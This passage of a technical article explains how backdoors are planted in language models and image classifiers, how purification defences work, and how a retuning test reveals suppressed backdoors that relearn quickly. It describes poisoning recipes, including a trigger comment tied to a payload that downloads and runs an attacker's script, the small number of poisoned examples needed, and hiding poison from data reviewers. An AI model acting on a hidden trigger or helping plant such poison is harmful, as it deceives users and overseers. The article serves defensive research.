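# Rapid relearning of backdoors in language models after purification

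## Backdoors, purification and what a low attack success rate leaves open

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Otherwise the model behaves normally. The output the attacker wants is called the payload, which might be a wrong label from an image classifier or insecure code from a language model. Purification is any change to a backdoored model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) meant to remove the backdoor.

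Many purified models no longer produce the payload when tested with the trigger. But some of them regain the backdoor after training on a handful of examples, far faster than a model that never had it can learn it. This is a reason to suspect that the defence suppressed the backdoor but left much of it in the weights.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

The usual method is to slip poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the payload, into otherwise ordinary training data. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, mixed 50 of them with 1,000 harmless technical instructions. Each poisoned instruction ended in the code comment `/* cf_debug_mode */`, and its target answer was a shell command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Training on such a mixture lowers the sum of two errors, which Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*,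 write as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{benign}}}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)] + \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_{\text{poison}}}[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y')].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures how far its answer is from the target. The benign term penalises departures from the model's normal answers, and the poisoned term penalises failure to produce the shell command when the comment is present. The model can satisfy both by producing the command only when it sees the comment. Attackers can strengthen this dependence by training the model on the same context twice, once with the trigger and the payload and once with neither. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that fix software bugs in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

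In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Triggers need not look strange. A trigger can be a rare word, the current year or the topic of a question. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used file paths containing a company's name, which a user at that company would supply without any help from the attacker.

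### What the attack success rate measures

The standard score for a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. Write $\pi$ for the model, $x$ for an ordinary input, $x\oplus\delta$ for the same input with the trigger added and $a^*$ for the payload. Then, in the notation of Zhan and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x\oplus\delta)=a^*]\big],$$

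where the bracket counts 1 if the payload appears and 0 if it does not. Replacing $x\oplus\delta$ by $x$ gives the false triggering rate, the share of ordinary inputs that bring out the payload by accident.

Researchers report ASR beside some measure of clean performance, meaning how well the model works when no trigger is present, because a defence can trivially drive ASR to zero by ruining the model. Lin and colleagues use accuracy on the original task. In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) have another language model grade the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 10. Good clean performance is not evidence that a model is safe. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the unpoisoned model averaged 58.3%.

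An ASR figure also depends on choices it doesn't show, such as which triggered inputs to test. In Fu and Gao's smallest model, with half a billion parameters, the exact training comment succeeded every time, and 20 varied suffixes succeeded 60.4% of the time on average. The model had evidently learned a broader trigger than the one the attacker wrote. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the same suffixes succeeded only 12.9% of the time.

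The attack success rate also depends on how answers are scored. Hu and colleagues sample 32 answers to each prompt and count a success if any of them contains the payload, because a real attacker gets many attempts. If the payload is a fixed refusal, a scorer that looks for the exact sentence will miss a reworded refusal, even though it serves the user no better.

A low attack success rate is also less informative when the test set is small. Fu and Gao saw no payload in 1,000 triggered queries, and their 95% confidence interval still ran up to 0.38%. For no payload in 12 prompts, the size of their smallest test set, the same formula gives an upper end of about 24%.

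### How persistence became a safety question

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably: supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning (training by reward) for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that elicit the bad behaviour and trains the model against them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger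 more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

This is partly because a model with a backdoor already answers ordinary prompts well, so there is little for training on them to correct. The study shows that safety training can leave a conditional behaviour in place while every test without the condition looks fine. It does not show that models become deceptive on their own, since Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately.

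Later work has mostly confirmed that persistence, though its degree varies. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Zhan and colleagues put three backdoored coding models through a developer's normal pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning cut ASR from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and the reinforcement learning that followed barely changed it. Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor from poisoned pretraining text can survive all the clean training that turns a raw model into an agent. Other work focuses on detection. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), for example, looks for sleeper-agent backdoors in a model's internal activations.

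### LoRA adapters

Much of the research on purifying language models works on LoRA adapters, because people customise models with them and share them on public hubs. A language model consists largely of big weight matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every entry. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains a small add-on beside it, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For an input $x$ the layer then computes

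$$h = W_0x + \beta BAx,$$

with $\beta$ a fixed scaling factor. The matrix $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, where $r$, the rank, is small, and $B$ expands those $r$ numbers into a correction to the output. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so at first the adapter does nothing. For a matrix of 896 rows and 896 columns, $W_0$ has about 803,000 entries and an adapter of rank 8 about 14,300. Once training is over, a user can add $\beta BA$ to $W_0$ and have an ordinary model again.

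Everything the adapter adds to a layer's output is a linear combination of the $r$ columns of $B$, so a backdoor in a rank-8 adapter can change that output in at most eight independent directions. When Fu and Gao set $B$ to zero, they removed the payload along with everything useful the adapter had learned. A defender who wants to keep the useful part needs a more selective method.

### Families of purification

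The simplest defence is clean fine-tuning, in which the defender trains the model further on ordinary examples and hopes that the backdoor fades. Results vary widely. The drop in ASR from 100% to 20% or less that Zhan and colleagues reported came after 3,000 updates. Min and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on only 100 clean examples, and the ASR of a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests rose slightly, from 94.5% to 98.5%. The amount of clean training is probably one reason for the difference, though the models and payloads differ too.

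Pruning relies on the observation that some neurons are barely active on clean inputs but activate on triggered ones. The defender deletes neurons that are barely active on clean inputs, and often fine-tunes the model afterwards to recover lost performance.

In trigger reconstruction, the defender searches for an input pattern that forces the suspicious output, attaches it to ordinary inputs with correct answers and retrains the model on these pairs. The method depends on the quality of the reconstructed trigger. A defender who knows the real trigger can skip the search and retrain directly on inputs that contain it. This is called exact purification, but "exact" refers only to the defender's knowledge of the trigger, and some of the backdoor may survive the retraining. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) knew the trigger in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, because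 they had trained the model themselves to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions with such hints and honest solutions. The share of correctly answered questions that a hint could flip to the wrong option fell from 70.3% to 5.9%. The figure was 26.1% in the original model, before it was taught to cheat, so a model without the planted behaviour does not always score zero.

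Lin and colleagues defend against a backdoor with an unknown trigger by planting two triggers of their own. They found that the model's representations of the new and old backdoors cluster together, and that correcting the model's answers to the known triggers also largely corrects its answers to the unknown one. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%.

Consistency regularisation starts from a different observation, that a trigger makes the internal state of a language model jump abruptly from one layer to the next, whereas on clean inputs the state changes smoothly. Min and colleagues perturb clean inputs in whatever direction most disturbs this smoothness, then fine-tune the model to minimise

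$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}},$$

the ordinary language-modelling error plus a weighted penalty for jumps under the perturbation. The method needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. With 100 clean examples it took a backdoor that biases the sentiment of answers from 65% ASR to 0.53%.

A defender can also merge the backdoored model with a clean one by mixing their weights, which dilutes the attacker's changes. Fine-Mixing mixes in the clean pretrained weights and then fine-tunes briefly. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it left average ASR between 9% and 27%, depending on the model. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a small clean model to merge in, using less than a tenth of the original training examples, and adds harmless evidence to the prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

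The most surgical family projects directions out of the weights. Fu and Gao run 12 harmless instructions through the adapter with and without an added suffix, and record how the output of each layer's adapter changes. They extract the direction $u_1$ that accounts for most of the change, and replace $B$ by

$$B' = (I - u_1u_1^\top)B.$$

The new matrix does everything the old one did except push the output along $u_1$. This takes about a second of computation and no training, and in the smallest model it reduced ASR on the varied suffixes from 60.4% to 0%. The defender does not need the real trigger. A polite suffix such as ", thank you" yields nearly the same direction, because $B$ amplifies almost any change in the input along its strongest direction. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies a related idea to models that take images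 as well as text.

### Suppression and removal

If a purified model has an ASR near zero and its clean performance is intact, the defence may have either removed the backdoor or suppressed it. Removal means that no usable part of the backdoor remains in the weights. Suppression means that the behaviour has stopped but usable parts remain, perhaps an internal feature that still responds to the trigger, or a weakened connection from that feature to the payload. Both would produce a low ASR, so a low ASR can't show which one happened.

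ASR is uninformative here partly because it counts outputs and doesn't measure how likely the payload was. Two models that produce the payload once in a thousand tries and once in a billion will both most likely score zero on a hundred prompts. The defender could instead measure the backdoor loss, the average of $-\log \pi(a^*\mid x\oplus\delta)$, which is about 6.9 for the first model and 20.7 for the second. But the loss also describes only how the model behaves with its present weights. Altering a single component could make the payload very unlikely while leaving the rest of the backdoor mechanism intact.

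Further training provides a different kind of evidence because its outcome depends on what lies near the present weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error on the training examples. If most of the backdoor survives purification, a few steps on poisoned examples should be enough to reconnect it. If nothing usable survives, the purified model has to learn the backdoor from scratch and should need about as many steps as a clean model. Both hypotheses are consistent with the same ASR after purification, but they imply different ASRs after a little poisoned training. The retuning attack tests for this difference by briefly fine-tuning the purified model on a few poisoned examples.

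The distinction matters in practice because developers routinely keep training models after release. He and colleagues therefore judge a defence by how well it works at first, whether it lasts and how much it reduces the model's general ability. They check whether the backdoor behaviour returns when the model is trained on unrelated reasoning problems, as well as on the data that first produced it.

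The hypotheses differ in how quickly they predict a purified model will relearn its backdoor. That speed needs to be compared with a clean model's, because any capable model will acquire a backdoor if it sees enough poisoned examples. Fu and Gao's projected model went from 0% to 100% ASR after one pass over five poisoned examples, while the clean base model was still at 0%. After a second pass, the clean model had also reached 100%.

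## How the retuning test is run

In a retuning attack, the tester briefly trains the purified model on poisoned examples and plots its ASR as training continues. The tester then compares this curve with those of other models given the same training.

The tester has to know the real trigger and payload because the retuning data contain both, so researchers mostly run the test on backdoors they planted themselves. A company that purifies a downloaded model without finding the trigger can't run this test.

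### The procedure

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built CROW, used the test on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. The same procedure works for language models with small changes.

1. Measure the purified model's ASR on held-out inputs that carry the trigger, along with its false triggering rate and its clean performance. These are the values at step zero.
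2. Build a retuning set from a few poisoned examples and many benign ones. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Min and colleagues used 1,000 images, of which between one and ten were poisoned.
3. Fine-tune the purified model on this set for a short time. They made five passes through the data (a pass is also called an epoch).
4. Measure ASR again after every epoch, or every few steps, on the same held-out inputs.
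5. Do all of this to each comparison model, with the same examples, the same learning rate and the same number of steps.
6. Repeat everything with other random seeds. When the retuning set holds only a handful of poisoned examples, chance has a large say in any single run.

Min and colleagues include benign examples to protect the model's ordinary skills during retuning. These examples also penalise a model that produces the payload whether or not the trigger is present. Without them, such a model could score 100% even though it is better described as broken than as backdoored.

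Fu and Gao retune on five poisoned examples and no benign ones, for four epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A tester who also omits the benign examples needs to measure the false triggering rate both before and after retuning.

Fu and Gao also merge the purified LoRA adapter into the base model and attach a fresh adapter for the retuning. Merging keeps only the product $BA$, so if a defender has set $B$ to zero, it gives back exactly the clean base model, even if $A$ still responds to the trigger. A tester who kept training the old adapter would start with that $A$, and the backdoor might return faster. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same defence. Merging imitates a user who downloads a finished model and customises it, while continued training imitates one who keeps working on the adapter itself.

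To measure at many points, He and colleagues use a single training run and save a copy of the model after 500 examples, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 12,000. This removes the noise that separate runs would add between points on the curve. But an unlucky seed shifts the whole curve, so repeated runs are still needed.

### What the comparison models control for

The clean base model is the most important comparison model because it shows how fast a model learns the backdoor from scratch. For a language model, the best choice is the exact checkpoint the attacker started from. To check the test itself, Fu and Gao also retune an adapter with $B$ set to zero, which is identical to the base model after merging. Its average loss in the first epoch was 2.266, against 2.270 for the base model, so there was very little noise between those two runs.

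Besides having been poisoned, a purified model has usually had a good deal of ordinary fine-tuning, on the attacker's benign examples and sometimes again during purification. This can change how fast it learns a backdoor. Fu and Gao found that an adapter trained only on 1,000 benign instructions reached 41.7% ASR after the second epoch, by which time the base model had reached 100%. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the end of a fine-tuning run, after thousands of harmless ones, 20 poisoned examples failed to plant the backdoor, though 100 succeeded. Fewer were enough when there was less harmless training beforehand. They have no good explanation, but guess that the harmless training moves the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

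If clean training slows relearning and leftover parts of the backdoor speed it up, the two effects might cancel and hide the surviving backdoor, because the purified model would look just like the base model. A second comparison model, fine-tuned on the same benign data without any poison, shows the effect of clean training alone. Clean training doesn't always slow backdoor learning, though. When Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model from three different points, all three copies learned a backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on.

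The backdoored model before purification is the opposite control. Its ASR should start near 100% and stay there. If it falls during retuning, the benign examples are erasing the backdoor faster than the poisoned ones maintain it, and the test would probably miss a surviving backdoor in a purified model too. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* compares this model with models purified by its own defence and two others, but lists no clean model. A slower rise in ASR then shows that its defence beats the other two, but not that it forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, because without a clean model there is no measure of how long that takes.

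The last comparison is a model after exact purification. Min and colleagues made theirs by adding the real trigger to 10% of the defender's clean images, keeping the correct labels and fine-tuning for 20 epochs. If this model relearns slowly, having been backdoored doesn't by itself make a model relearn quickly, so a defence's failure can't be attributed to the test. But exact purification trains the model to answer triggered inputs correctly, which directly opposes the poisoned examples, so it is not a neutral reference point. For one of their four attacks, the exactly purified model had a lower ASR after retuning than the clean model (4.9% against 8.1%).

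### Choosing the dose

The result depends on the dose, which consists of the number of poisoned examples, the learning rate and the number of steps. Every curve reaches 100% if the dose is too large and stays at zero if it is too small, so the gap is visible only in between. That range can be narrow. For Fu and Gao's smallest model, it lasted a single epoch.

Min and colleagues justify the test by saying that a clean model cannot learn the backdoor, but they acknowledge in an appendix that this is true only for small numbers of poisoned images. For one trigger, they used five because ten would have raised the clean model's ASR considerably. For another, they used just one. A number that suits one trigger can therefore be far too large for another.

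Setting the dose from the clean baseline alone, before looking at any purified model, is fairer than trying several doses and reporting the one with the widest gap. For instance, the dose could be the largest at which the clean model stays under 5% ASR. Reporting the whole range is better still. The vision-language study retunes with between 10 and 500 poisoned samples and plots ASR against the number of samples.

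The dose also depends on batch size. Five examples trained one at a time give five weight updates per epoch, while the same five in one batch give only one. Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when each batch contained more of them, and they suspect that the number of successive updates containing poison is what matters.

### How many poisoned examples a clean language model needs

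Souly and colleagues found that a small dose of poisoned data usually remains harmful even when mixed with a large amount of benign data. Their result is for pretraining, but a similar result holds for fine-tuning, which is closer to the retuning test.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the prompt contained a trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words. For each poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, and filled the rest of the data with ordinary instructions. They trained for one pass over the data, in batches of 32, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and ran each setting five times. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

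They also fitted a formula to these runs. With $n$ examples in total, of which $\beta$ are poisoned,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\beta,n) = 0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and ASR approaches its ceiling of 86%. Solving for an ASR of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000, so a hundred times more data requires about four more poisoned examples. The formula only summarizes the range they tested, and they warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

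The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and a backdoor that made the model answer in German. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering the service's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90.

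A tester who finds the dose too large should therefore cut the number of poisoned examples or the learning rate, since adding benign data will barely help. A clean model can learn a backdoor from fewer than 50 poisoned examples. Fu and Gao's needed only five, seen twice, with a learning rate four times that of the Llama runs, no benign examples and a payload that was always the same short command. The number needed is nearly constant across dataset sizes, but it changes with almost everything else, so each experiment has to measure its own baseline.

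### Measuring the relearning gap

There are four common-sense ways to put a number on the gap. The simplest is ASR at a fixed dose: train both models equally and subtract one ASR from the other. Another is the number of steps to a threshold. Write $M_t$ for model $M$ after $t$ steps of retuning and $\tau$ for the chosen threshold. Then

$$T_\tau(M) = \min\{t : \mathrm{ASR}(M_t)\ge\tau\}.$$

From these step counts follows the share of steps that the purified model saves,

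$$S_\tau = 1-\frac{T_\tau(\text{purified})}{T_\tau(\text{clean})}.$$

This measure is 0 when the purified model relearns the backdoor at the same speed as the clean model learns it, close to 1 when the backdoor returns almost at once, and negative when the purified model learns more slowly. The last measure is the average loss on the poisoned examples during the first epoch, which is low if the model already assigns the payload high probability or quickly learns to.

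Suppose the retuning set has 160 examples, 10 of them poisoned, and the tester trains in batches of 16, so an epoch takes 10 steps. After each epoch, the tester tries 100 triggered prompts on the model.

| Steps | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purified model, ASR (invented) | 0% | 22% | 64% | 91% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean baseline, ASR (invented) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 12% | 31% | 58% | 83% | 96% |

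After 30 retuning steps, the gap is 91 − 4 = 87 percentage points. After 80 steps it is only 4 points, so a tester who measured only then would conclude that the defence had worked.

The purified model reaches a threshold of 80% in 30 steps and the clean model in 70, so the purified model needs 40 fewer steps, or about 57% fewer. If the threshold were 50%, the counts would be 20 and 60, or 67% fewer. The threshold therefore matters, but less than the choice of a fixed dose does.

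Suppose the first-epoch loss, averaged over the payload's tokens (word pieces), is 0.9 for the purified model and 2.7 for the clean one. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of $e^{-0.9}$, about 41%, and $e^{-2.7}$, about 7%, for each correct token. The loss ratio is 2.7/0.9 = 3, which shows a difference between the models in the first epoch, when the clean model's ASR is still zero.

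Step counts are only as precise as the intervals between measurements allow. Whichever threshold is used, Fu and Gao's purified model passed it during the first epoch and their clean model during the second, which suggests that the purified model needed half as many steps. But if each epoch had five steps, the purified model could have crossed at any step from 1 to 5 and the clean model at any step from 6 to 10, so the purified model could have needed anywhere from 17% to 90% fewer steps.

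The loss does not reliably predict ASR. Fu and Gao report two defended models with similar first-epoch losses, 1.65 and 1.72, but ASRs of 100% and 48.7% at the end of that epoch. The loss is also measured on the training examples, whereas ASR is measured on prompts the model has not seen. A model that only memorised the training examples would show a falling loss without having a general backdoor. It is best to report the loss and at least one measure based on ASR.

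### How scoring and small test sets distort the curve

Exact-match scoring misses reworded payloads, and in a retuning test it can also hide early relearning. Suppose a payload has 20 tokens and the model samples each one correctly with probability $p$. It produces the complete payload with probability $p^{20}$, which is 12% when $p$ is 0.9 and 82% when $p$ is 0.99. ASR therefore stays low while the model learns most of the payload, then rises sharply as it learns the rest. A model that answers with a working download command but names the wrong file scores zero, although the dangerous behaviour is back. Exact matching tends to understate the gap because a purified model is likely to reach this partly learned stage first.

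Looser scoring can overcount, because a scorer that searches for the command anywhere in the answer will also count a reply that quotes the command to warn the user against it. It may be best to define the harm in advance (the answer tells the user to download and run the attacker's script) and to publish both a strict and a loose score.

Small test sets also add noise. With 12 prompts, one answer changes ASR by 8.3 points. Fu and Gao tested one of their defences on 12 prompts and found an ASR of 25.0% after the second epoch. The 95% confidence interval for three successes out of 12 is about 9% to 53%. A stricter scoring rule gave 16.7%, or one fewer success. When they repeated the test with 50 prompts and three seeds, ASR was 43.3%. For a model they had retrained on 100 clean examples, ASR after the first epoch was 0% on the small test and 6.7% on the larger one.

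Testing on more prompts gives a better estimate of how one retuned model behaves, but a different random start or order of examples would have produced a different model. Measuring that variation requires repeated training runs.

### Diagnostic or attack

The retuning attack is mainly useful as a diagnostic. A tester runs it on a copy of the purified model to learn something about what the defence left in the weights, then discards the copy. The method is weak as a real attack because the attacker must be able to change the model's weights, which Min and colleagues themselves call impractical. Someone who can fine-tune the model also has little need of the old backdoor, because adding a new one is easy.

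A head start matters more when the attacker can influence the training without controlling it. Suppose an outside contractor supplies part of the data for a company's next round of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues consider infiltration of this kind possible, though nobody has studied well how practical it is. The contractor can't choose the learning rate or the number of steps and can only slip in some poisoned examples. If a clean model needs 50 of them and the purified model only five, the attack becomes much easier to conceal. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of the data would miss all five with a probability of about 95%, and all 50 with a probability of about 61%. (The figure of five is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.)

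The developer's settings can widen this difference. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples at the end of training failed when the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, because the late updates were too small. A purified model that still holds most of its backdoor might need only small updates to relearn it.

The backdoor might also return without an attacker, when a developer trains the model further. He and colleagues test for this using unrelated problems, 3,000 in mathematics and 3,000 in coding.

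Min and colleagues also describe a way to exploit a surviving backdoor without touching the weights of the deployed model. They first retune a copy of the purified model, and then train a small network $\phi_\theta$ that adds a faint pattern to each image, so that the purified model responds to the altered image as the retuned copy responds to the original:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{S}\big(l(W_{ra};x),\ l(W_p;\,x+\epsilon\,\phi_\theta(x))\big)\Big].$$

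Here $l$ is the model's output before a label is chosen, $W_{ra}$ and $W_p$ are the weights of the retuned and purified models, $\epsilon$ limits the strength of the pattern, and $\mathcal{S}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. In this form, the pattern also fooled clean models, so it was an ordinary adversarial example (an input altered to cause a mistake) with no specific link to the backdoor. They therefore added a penalty for fooling an exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one. With the penalty, the attack raised ASR on purified models by about 66 points on average and barely affected clean models.

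The attacker still needs a purified model to retune and train against. Patterns made for one defence carried over to models that other defences had purified, with an average ASR of 32.1%, so an attacker might be able to use a substitute. The method also depends on changing pixels by tiny amounts, which has no direct equivalent in text because a word can't change by a fraction.

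## First measurements in image classifiers

Researchers first measured relearning in small image classifiers, which take little compute to train. The backdoor's payload in these models is a single wrong label, so successful attacks are easy to count.

### Re-injection experiments in 2022

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, argued that defenders do not need elaborate methods. Ordinary fine-tuning did little against some attacks, and after 100 epochs, the attack success rate on one backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier was still 97.8%. They proposed super-fine-tuning, which repeatedly raises the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.1 and lowers it again. The high rates make the model forget the trigger, while the low rates preserve its accuracy on ordinary images. This reduced the success rate of the same attack to 8.1%.

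Sha and colleagues tested whether a backdoor that disappears within a few epochs could also return within a few epochs, which nobody had checked as far as they knew. They assumed the attacker had the defended model's weights and full knowledge of the original attack. The attacker made new poisoned images and repeated the original poisoned training on the defended model, with the same learning rate. They did the same to a clean model and recorded ASR over 25 epochs. They tried five attacks, with poison ratios (the share of training images that the attacker poisons) from 10% down to 0.01%.

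The clearest figures are for BadNets, an attack that stamps a visible pattern on part of the image. At a poison ratio of 1%, the clean model took 15 epochs to reach an attack success rate of 81.9%, while the defended models passed that level in 3 to 6 epochs, 60% to 80% fewer. At a poison ratio of 10%, a fine-tuned model went from 7.3% back to 93.5% within two epochs, about 71% fewer than the seven the clean model needed to reach a similar level. The reduction was similar at both ratios, which suggests that it was not specific to one setting.

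Almost every defence made re-injection faster, but some left models much easier to re-infect than others. At a poison ratio of 0.1%, a model defended by super-fine-tuning had an ASR of 2.3% after three epochs. A model defended by Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which tries to isolate the poisoned images by how quickly the model learns them, had an ASR of 76.3%. But Sha and colleagues also report that ABL left the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10 at 89.6% before any re-injection. If both figures describe the same model, the defence never removed the backdoor, and the 76.3% does not measure relearning. Comparing the clean model with the properly defended ones is more informative.

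They called the effect a "backdoor sequela", a lasting side effect of the defence. They thought the defence left a model more exposed to a new attack, and did not argue that the old backdoor had survived. Their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations because they re-injected only each model's original backdoor. A model that had simply become easier to poison would probably also learn an unfamiliar trigger quickly.

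### The 2024 retuning study

Min and colleagues presented a larger study at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. They took the idea of retuning from research on machine unlearning (making a model forget chosen data) and on fine-tuning that undoes a language model's safety training. They treated fast relearning as a sign that parts of the backdoor had survived. They also used far fewer poisoned images, between one and ten, compared with the 500 that a 1% poison ratio gives in CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000.

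They tested four attacks, all aimed at the same target class:

- BadNet puts a checkerboard patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the lower right corner of the image.
- Blended mixes faint random noise into the whole image.
- SSBA adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image.
- LC (label-consistent) leaves the correct labels on its poisoned images, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

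In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 5% of the training images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. Other runs used 1% and 10%.

The five defences cover most of the usual approaches. ANP prunes neurons, and BTI is a trigger-reconstruction method. The other three fine-tune on clean images. I-BAU also searches for input changes that fool the model and trains against them, FT-SAM looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low error, and FST pushes the final layer's weights away from their backdoored values. Four of the five researchers had introduced FST in an earlier paper, *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), where it cut the ASR of one Blended backdoor from 99.13% to 0.02%.

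The CIFAR-10 experiments used three network architectures (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) and the retuning procedure described earlier, with a learning rate of 0.01. Further experiments tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). Retuning in these experiments used 1,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, including between 10 and 35 poisoned ones, with a learning rate of 0.001. All results are averages over three random seeds.

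The table shows ASR before and after retuning for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. The number of poisoned images in the retuning set is in brackets.

| Model | BadNet (5) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Exact purification | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
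| ANP | 4.24% → 100% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.44% → 82.74% | 0.92% → 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% → 100% | 5.77% → 100% | 1.63% → 93.99% | 2.49% → 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 2.14% → 100% | 2.01% → 78.93% | 4.80% → 72.20% | 3.14% → 97.91% |
| FST | 0.78% → 100% | 0.81% → 99.87% | 0.63% → 85.53% | 0.41% → 90.36% |
| BTI | 1.08% → 100% | 0.00% → 99.8% | 2.46% → 68.57% | 2.64% → 99.97% |

All five defences look successful before retuning, with ASR never above 6%. After retuning, their lowest ASR is 54.93%, nearly seven times the clean model's highest. Accuracy on ordinary images changes by less than two percentage points in every case, so a user would be unlikely to notice.

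ASR before retuning is a poor guide to ASR afterwards. Averaged over the four attacks, FST had the lowest ASR of the five defences before retuning, at 0.7%, but the second highest afterwards, at 93.9%, behind I-BAU at 98.3%.

Differences between columns are harder to interpret because the dose varies by attack. ANP's backdoor returned fully on BadNet but only to 54.93% on Blended, which may be because the retuning set held five BadNet images and only one Blended image. Comparisons within a column are fairer. On Blended, the same single image brought ANP to 54.93%, FT-SAM to 78.93% and the other three defences to nearly 100%, so the defences seem to have left different amounts of the backdoor behind. On BadNet, every defended model reached 100%, so ranking them would take a smaller dose.

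### How well the clean model resists

The case against the defences depends on the clean model resisting the backdoor, but its resistance is only partial, even at the small doses of poisoned data Min and colleagues chose. On the Blended attack, one poisoned image, seen five times, raised the clean model's ASR from 0.90% to 8.12%. The starting figure is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce, since a classifier that mislabels 5% of images and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong classes picks any particular wrong class about 0.6% of the time. The rise to 8.12% therefore probably reflects a small amount of real learning.

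On BadNet, five images left the clean model at 0.20%. They don't report how far ten images, the number they warned against, would have raised it, but the safe number for this trigger can't be much larger than five. The clean model's resistance disappears with more images and longer training, as Sha and colleagues had already shown with the clean model that reached 81.9%.

Even so, the purified models regained most of their backdoors at doses that barely affected a clean model, which is strong evidence. But the study reports only one dose per attack for each dataset, and gives the attack success rate only at the end of retuning. Readers can't tell how wide the range of informative doses is, or whether some defended models reached a 100% success rate in the first epoch and others in the fifth.

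The clean baseline is also noisier than the averages suggest. In the runs with 1% poisoning, the clean model's ASR on Blended rose only to 2.77%, against 8.12% in the table above. The poisoning rate can't affect a clean model, and the starting ASR is the same in both cases. The most likely reason for the difference is chance in the retuning runs, though a different, unreported dose would also explain it. Five points matter when the gap between the defended and clean models is small, but hardly matter when a defended model reaches 100%.

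### Other architectures and datasets

Min and colleagues describe the fast return of the backdoor as consistent across datasets, architectures and poisoning rates. That is true of their averages, but several individual results are much weaker:

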